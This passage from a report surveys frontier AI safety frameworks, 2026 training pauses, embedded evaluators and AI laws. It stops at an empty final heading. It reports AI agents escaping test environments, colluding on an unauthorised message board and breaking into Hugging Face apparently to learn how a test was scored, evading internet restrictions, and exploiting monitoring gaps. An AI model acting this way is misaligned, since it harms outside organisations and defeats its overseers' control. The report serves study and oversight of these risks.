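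Google DeepMind tests for each Critical Capability Level with an early-warning threshold, which a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. When a model reaches that threshold, the company studies it more closely and plans safeguards. If the model reaches the Critical Capability Level itself, the company prepares a safety case and reviews it before releasing the model to the public. The third version of the framework extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Google DeepMind also recommends a RAND security level for each capability level, with the strictest protection for models that could automate AI research.

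The early warnings have had some effect. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, it reported that the model had reached the early-warning threshold for help with weapons. The company said it had added safeguards as a precaution, although it had not concluded that the model had reached the Critical Capability Level.

In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind was unusually open about its dependence on competitors. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection, and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic gave similar reasoning a year later in version 3.0 of its framework. Google DeepMind's provision is looser than OpenAI's clause, because the company set no comparable conditions for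 using it and did not promise to announce when it had.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

The table describes the frameworks that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published in February 2025 and the one that xAI completed that August.

| | Thresholds | Condition for halting | Allowance for rivals or existing tools | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Moderate, high and critical risk, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons | Stop development at critical risk; withhold release at high risk | A critical model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Outside experts help to identify threats |
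| xAI | Test scores, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | May shut down a system temporarily if it makes a catastrophe more likely | May release a model that fails a test if the expected benefits outweigh the risks | May publish information that outsiders could review |
| Microsoft | Low to critical risk, for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy | Pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including downloadable models | Outside experts may help with tests; internal audit and board oversight |
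| Amazon | One critical threshold each for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research | Withhold release until safeguards are ready | Counts only help beyond what public research and tools provide | Outside specialists help to test models |

Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" can work like a competitor clause. If a rival has already released a model that lets amateurs carry out a certain attack, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable that attack, even if it is just as dangerous. The rival's release would have changed whether the threshold applied, so Meta wouldn't have to lower its safeguards or announce anything. Microsoft and Amazon also compare their models with what is already available, though this may count for less in their decisions.

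Companies have a good reason to make such comparisons, since withholding information available in any library protects nobody. But a rival can still add safeguards to its AI model or withdraw it, unless people have downloaded it. If each company treats the others' models as part of the existing risk, no company is responsible for the risk that they create together.

xAI's numerical limits are easier to check than the other companies' descriptions. However, they can be lenient. One of them allows a model to lie in up to half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. A model can also do well on a test and still behave badly in other situations, so a precise number is useful only if the test measures the right thing.

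### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Three organisations have compared the frameworks, and their methods lead to different impressions of the same documents.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* mainly lists features such as thresholds, security measures and conditions for halting, and quotes the relevant passages from all twelve companies. This shows what has become normal in the industry and makes omissions easy to notice. It doesn't assess how good each feature is, so Microsoft's promise to pause and a much vaguer one can both count as conditions for halting.

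SaferAI, a French non-profit that promotes stricter risk management, graded the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). It used 65 criteria, drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to assess how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and how they govern the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52 per cent, so most companies could improve considerably by copying their rivals.

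The companies were weakest in nearly the same areas. They generally did not state in numbers how much risk they would accept, such as a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe each year. They also rarely looked systematically for unknown dangers or specified the level of ability at which they would stop development. The last finding is compatible with METR's count of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, because METR recorded whether a company had written such a condition, while SaferAI judged how clearly the company had defined it.

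SaferAI's scores are low partly because of the standard it chose. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance that a pump will fail from decades of records, but AI developers have no comparable data on catastrophes, so an honest developer may have good reason to avoid giving a precise figure. SaferAI and METR also evaluated documents, and a company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or take precautions it never wrote down.

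The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, collects evidence on companies' frameworks, safety tests, governance and other conduct for its AI Safety Index, and a panel of outside experts awards grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, while Google DeepMind received a C, xAI a D and Meta a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses human abilities.

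The index can reveal a gap between a company's promises and its conduct, which a study of frameworks alone would miss. But a single letter grade combines very different things and depends on the judgment of a few experts. A company may also score higher by answering the institute's questions more fully, as companies did in the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

None of the three graders is neutral. METR helped invent safety frameworks and needs developers' cooperation for its work. In November 2026, OpenAI granted METR and three other organisations access for independent assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. SaferAI campaigns for the kind of risk management that its criteria reward. The Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which is consistent with the weight its index gives to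 the dangers of future AI. These positions do not make the findings wrong. METR and SaferAI quote passages that readers can check, but the index's letter grades are harder to verify because they rest on the panel's judgment.

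## Pauses, delays and outside evaluators in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work on their most advanced models several times, and both said they lost ground to competitors as a result. Most of the pauses in training followed incidents in which a company's own AI agents got out of their test environments. Anthropic also delayed one training run without such an incident. Outsiders could confirm few of the dates. That autumn, both companies also let in outside evaluators, who can report problems but cannot stop a training run or a release.

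### The July incident

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the computer systems of the model-sharing company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

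This account has gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the three investigators, two from METR and one from another safety non-profit, spent only six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. No court has yet ruled on that claim.

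### What the two companies held back

| When (2026) | What the company did | Trigger | Length | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release | Fear of misuse | About four months | Anyone could see the release date, but not when the model was ready |
| August | OpenAI paused training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and put its largest planned run on hold | The July incident and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; the large run waited until 28 August | OpenAI |
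| August | Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments | Break-ins by its own models during tests | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got around internet restrictions | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | OpenAI |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | No end date | Anyone could see that the model was missing, but not the test results |
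| November | Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model, the first and longest stage of training | No incident | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic, which also told investors |
| From 30 November | Anthropic promised to wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | No incident | 14 days for each model | Nobody named |

OpenAI announced the August pause on the 18th, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had already said it could not rule out the highest danger level for Astra. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Anthropic later disclosed in its share prospectus that four models had reached outside systems because a testing partner had mistakenly left internet access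 on, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

News agencies linked OpenAI's September pause to different incidents, but in both accounts the company was responding to something that had already gone wrong. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the pause to 20 September, when an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

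A pause after an accident is weaker evidence of self-restraint than a pause without one. OpenAI had just learned that its agents could escape, and carrying on unchanged would have risked another break-in, followed by lawsuits and political anger. Any company might stop in that position. The pauses were still voluntary, and OpenAI later said that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost".

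Besides taking its training systems offline, OpenAI says it now regularly has teams of its strongest models try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses first. Outsiders have not confirmed that these measures were complete before training resumed.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits staff had set (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September 2026). This case comes closest to what a safety framework is meant to achieve, because a test revealed a problem and the company gave up a planned product. But the decision came soon after two accidents, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing.

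Anthropic's delay of pretraining is the clearest case of a company showing restraint without an accident to prompt it. Amodei said the delay was not a response to a security incident or a credible concern about one (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment work, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. Amodei said the company would postpone the run again if necessary.

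The longest delay was to Anthropic's Mythos. According to the technology blog Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Withholding Mythos from general release did not fully contain it, because an unauthorised group gained access in April, on the day Anthropic announced the model.

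### Amodei's two essays

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He argued that refusing to build AI would deny people its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, but that "building it too fast is reckless". He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies admit embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's.
2. Democratic governments and the industry work together to control the pace of development.
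3. The United States seeks agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its limits on chip exports.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which was the only one a company could take alone. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. In the following days, he said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that companies should not wait for a law or a regulatory exemption before strengthening their safeguards, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. He acknowledged that evaluations and monitoring were expensive but said that pacing would be "well worth this cost".

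In the second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei explained how he expects one company's good conduct to spread. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. This is the race to the top that Anthropic had hoped its safety policy would start, and Amodei thinks it can counteract the commercial pressure to cut corners.

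In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a company that leads in order to set an example also draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks the example is not worth the extra speed because he considers even Anthropic's standards inadequate.

The second essay also describes a law with five parts. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test these models, and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Embedded evaluators would check whether safety practices worked as described. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. Finally, it would control the pace of frontier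 development by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Developers have used AI for years to filter data and write code, and few people object. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without any human understanding the process, and the successor might do the same. As a speed limit, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a shorter, voluntary version of this, and work on alignment and security is exempt.

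If a company finishes a better model every 60 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research for a little under a quarter of the time. A 60-day wait would keep those researchers permanently one model behind, because each model would become available to them just as its successor was finished.

### OpenAI's statement of 30 November, and Google

On the day Amodei's second essay was published, Altman and Greg Brockman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI surpasses people, whereas Amodei wants to limit how fast it improves itself. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI reasoned that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. The limits could loosen as safety measures improve and people become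 more capable.

Under OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds, the main question before a developer passed the first one would be whether people could still monitor its models. OpenAI says this has become harder as models have improved. The company said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same.

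These are proposals for the industry, without a date. In September, OpenAI had taken a firmer position on one point. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as writing that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". OpenAI would still have to decide what counts as fully autonomous and as safe. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much more modest, but it is specific enough to tell whether the company has kept it.

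Google focused mostly on shared rules in these weeks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already proposed a gate for frontier models in July, and according to Tech Trenches, Amodei's law has the same basic design. Google was also discussing safety with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it signed the White House accord. None of this committed Google to slow its own training, so if OpenAI or Anthropic paused, it could not count on Google to wait.

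### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had disclosed the delay to investors before Amodei wrote about it. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, the company said it had postponed pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and affect revenue. Companies list many possible losses in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning does not prove that the delay hurt the company.

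The prospectus also describes pressure in the opposite direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic would admit evaluators on its own but regarded a slower pace as something the whole industry had to adopt. He also found that its core business plan was to have AI help build better AI, and that it expected to lose to rivals if that failed. Yet the company conceded that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The speed limit that Amodei proposed a month later would slow the AI development on which the business plan depends.

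Investors do not seem to have been alarmed by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of 30 November, when the news made headlines. Tech Trenches cautions, however, that index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The safety benefit may be much smaller than the commercial cost. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated the effects with a model of how AI speeds up its own development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

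| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In Lifland's model, the six-week postponement of pretraining delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The postponement has so much less effect than the 14-day wait because Anthropic's researchers carry on with other work in the meantime, whereas the wait interrupts the use of AI in research each time a better model appears. All these figures have wide margins of error. They also depend on the company observing the wait throughout a period of very rapid progress, when it would have the most to lose by waiting.

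A delay can also be useful without slowing the field much. If Anthropic spent the six weeks making its weights harder to steal, the new model would be safer from its first day, regardless of when other companies finished theirs.

### Anthropic opens its offices to METR

Embedded evaluators could settle some of these uncertainties, because they see records that a company doesn't publish. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, since a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider can. The comparison is imperfect, as Anthropic admits, because a bank doesn't choose its examiners, and they act with a regulator's authority.

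Customer data, legally protected communications and the design of the models remain off limits to the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about model design because evaluators may also work for its rivals. The company says it will usually try to share such details when a safety question depends on them. It also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on risk.

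METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may redact only narrow categories of information agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly that a redaction went too far, without revealing what it covered. These terms followed hard bargaining. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers published, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

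Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators, with METR at the highest and others below it. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, is at the lowest level and needs permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more than SecureBio does and can publish without permission, subject to redactions.

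### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement during the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitors its agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents carry out hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in the safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

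The next arrangement was larger. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations. The table summarises their terms, as described by the evaluators, by OpenAI, and by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential details, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
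| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some results, but mainly advice for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model saved during the run, and records of its behaviour | Findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests | A report with possible redactions and no results for models used only inside OpenAI |

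The rules on conversations are especially restrictive. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning from the monitoring system, for example, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

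Transluce will receive models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, which may contain signs of deception that its final answer does not. It can ask for further access, and will report what OpenAI granted and refused. Altman had promised employee-level access in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

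In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators may ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. It plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

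OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly. The three have a grievance against OpenAI, but the terms Apollo and Transluce published support their complaint about access. Whatever the reason for them, the firings may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

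### Conflicts of interest

Developers choose their evaluators, as they do the auditors under the White House accord, and evaluators may want to be invited back. Money can add to the pressure to please the developers. METR accepts no money from AI companies and relies on donors and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Transluce is also taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff.

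Some of the other evaluators have closer ties to the companies. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate Anthropic's models, and Accenture and Anthropic have agreed to spend at least $1 billion each on developing new safeguards. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work, since its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Such work can make models safer, but it does less to hold the company to account.

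Outside evaluation also creates a confidentiality problem, because an evaluator who has worked inside Anthropic knows things that would be useful to OpenAI. So METR keeps its embedded team's work from its other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

### What evaluators cannot stop

Evaluators at both companies have the right to inspect and publish, but not to halt anything. For example, in a report of 5 November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that the company's own use of AI probably caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic released two new models four days later. METR had not asked for a delay and had no power to require one.

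The team's small size is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Employee-level access also gives the team the large volume of documents that an employee receives, and the team has to design its own tests. Krell still preferred the arrangement to none. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and hoped that every frontier developer would copy it.

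OpenAI's four projects also leave out what Mowshowitz regards as an evaluator's main job, checking whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The projects cover models, tests and monitoring systems, so an evaluator could do them all well without learning whether OpenAI had stopped training on the day it said it had.

### Objections to the pauses, and replies

Tech Trenches complains that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's delay, because they never saw the original November date for pretraining and will not see the work begin in January. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research under the 14-day rule, and has not said that anyone will check which projects used a new model. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge difficult cases, which would help if Anthropic appointed one to do so and published the result. In the meantime, the prospectus offers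 some assurance because there are penalties for misleading investors, and Tech Trenches itself accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

Critics also note that the companies kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading. OpenAI began to release Astra between its August and September pauses. Altman's distinction between pacing and stopping partly answers this criticism, because a company can sell models that have passed its tests while it takes longer over the next ones. But it still lets companies slow down where customers will notice least. Anthropic's four months without a general release of Mythos and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence of sacrifice, because both kept a finished or nearly finished product from most customers.

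The proposed rules might also benefit the companies that propose them. Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its share offering, can pay for embedded evaluators and withstand a 60 to 90-day wait more easily than a small developer trying to catch up. Amodei's law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most small firms would be exempt, but a challenger would face all its requirements just as it became a serious competitor. But a waiting period also reduces a leader's advantage, because the leader can't immediately use its best model to help build the next one.

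Lifland objects that the companies are doing too little. He doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, so he thinks a delay of weeks or months would not be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, then resume slowly if China refused. Amodei still rejects a pause, but he concedes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and gives this as a reason for a law that would bind his company and its rivals.

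## Voluntary frameworks written into law

Amodei's proposed law does not exist yet, but weaker laws already cover his company. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to have safety frameworks, and the European Union accepts a similar document as evidence that a developer is meeting its legal duties. California can also fine a company for breaking its framework. Under these laws, companies still write most of their frameworks' contents themselves.

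### What SB 53 requires

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047.

The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, used outside estimates and found only three models above the computing threshold in May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. That count is probably too low, because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used. Anthropic has no model on the list but treats itself as covered by the law.

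A large developer has five main duties:

- It must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.
- It must publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessment.
- It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.
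- It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- It must not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and it must give them an anonymous way to do so inside the company.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

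The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. An analysis by the California Legislature confirms that a developer can be penalized for failing to comply with its own framework. This is the law's most important change to self-governance, because a company that broke its framework before 2026 risked only bad publicity. But the penalty is small. Even for a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales.

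### What the company still decides

SB 53 requires a framework to explain how the developer sets its capability thresholds and chooses its safeguards, but doesn't set the thresholds or how strong the safeguards should be. This can favor developers that make vague commitments. Suppose one developer writes that outside experts will test every new model for three weeks, and another that it will seek outside advice "where appropriate". If both release a model after one week of outside testing, only the first has broken the law.

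An early dispute concerned wording of this kind. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and that its wording had been unclear.

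California's legislators considered leaving fewer of these decisions to companies. CSIS reports that they added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, so a developer only has to disclose whether it used outside evaluators. According to the law firm Steptoe, earlier proposals also included a "kill switch" for certain AI systems.

SB 53 also lets the developer decide whether to release a dangerous model. CSIS gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which no authority could have forced the company to withhold. A less cautious developer with the same model could have published its risk assessment and started selling the model.

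### The European Code of Practice

The EU began with a binding law and then added a voluntary code. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are broadly worded, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Developers can sign and follow the Code or show that they comply in another way.

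Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by the Act, and companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information.

The EU's rules reach further than California's. Their heaviest duties apply to models trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, a tenth of California's threshold, and CSIS counted about fifteen models between the two thresholds. Signatories of the Code must also consider large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the American laws don't cover. The Code calls for outside evaluation, but a developer can avoid it if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

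Signatories still define their own levels of acceptable risk, but they have to submit their full frameworks to the European AI Office, which can challenge them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order stronger safeguards and take a model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. A European fine could therefore hurt a large developer far more than a Californian fine could.

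### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original bill would have forbidden developers to release models that posed too great a risk, and would have required outside evaluation. Legislators removed both provisions, along with protection for whistleblowers, and the final law closely resembles SB 53. Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires outside evaluation.

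| | Outside evaluation | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Optional, but the developer must say whether it took place | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Optional, as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency | Developers |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Compulsory | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Developers and outside evaluators |
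| EU Code of Practice | Required, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Developers that sign |

In Illinois, evaluators must report where a developer has failed to comply, and can face penalties if they neglect their duties. The threat of penalties gives them a reason to be strict that auditors under the White House accord lack. CSIS worries that it may also discourage small research groups from doing this work. Like the accord's auditors, Illinois evaluators check a company against rules it wrote itself.

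### Two documents for each company

Once a company can be fined for breaking its framework, it has a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document to comply with the law and kept their older policies as voluntary ones.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy the "baseline legal requirements" of SB 53 and the EU Code. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its Preparedness Framework would continue to cover practices "that go beyond current legal requirements".

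Much of the content is the same. OpenAI sorts abilities into three tiers in the legal document, and for cyberattacks and biological weapons the upper two closely match the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework. There are two notable differences:

- The legal document covers harmful manipulation, which the EU Code requires. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. It calls its new approach "exploratory" and has not yet defined any tiers for this risk.
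- The legal document's section on safeguards has no equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's rule to halt development of Critical models. There, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

Anthropic's legal document covers cyberattacks, which the company left out of version 3.0 of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy two months later.

### Are voluntary promises now easier to change?

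Separating the documents makes the voluntary promises easier to change, though by less than it might seem. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which was in its voluntary policy, so SB 53's duty to justify changes did not clearly apply. Anthropic explained its reasons anyway. If the commitment had been in the legal document, Anthropic could still have withdrawn it by publishing a new version with its reasons, because SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its framework but not for weakening it.

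The split between the two documents matters more when a company breaks a promise without withdrawing it. If OpenAI broke its rule to halt development by continuing some work on Astra in August 2026, it violated the Preparedness Framework. But by then OpenAI had designated the other document as its framework under SB 53, which makes it harder for the state to seek a penalty.

The law can still apply to a voluntary policy. SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and consumer law forbids deception more generally. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while secretly ignoring it could violate both.

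Keeping two documents also makes some sense, because Anthropic would probably choose easier goals for its Frontier Safety Roadmap if each missed goal could lead to a $1 million penalty and a public court case. But some of the company's newer voluntary measures overlap with existing legal requirements. Williams and Freund found the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports broadly consistent with what SB 53 and the EU Code require companies to give officials, so the voluntary part is mainly publishing it.

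### Enforcement so far

The biggest American safety case against a frontier developer seems to rely on older laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, and neither claim depends on SB 53.

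One reason may be how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the break-in caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute that the break-in met any of these conditions.

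The older laws also allow stronger remedies. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. If the court agrees, companies will have reason to take their voluntary promises more seriously, whichever document contains them, and to make fewer of them.

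OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Bonta had subpoenaed the company at the end of September, but his office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, requested an injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. None of the framework laws would require such oversight.

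### What the companies have lobbied for

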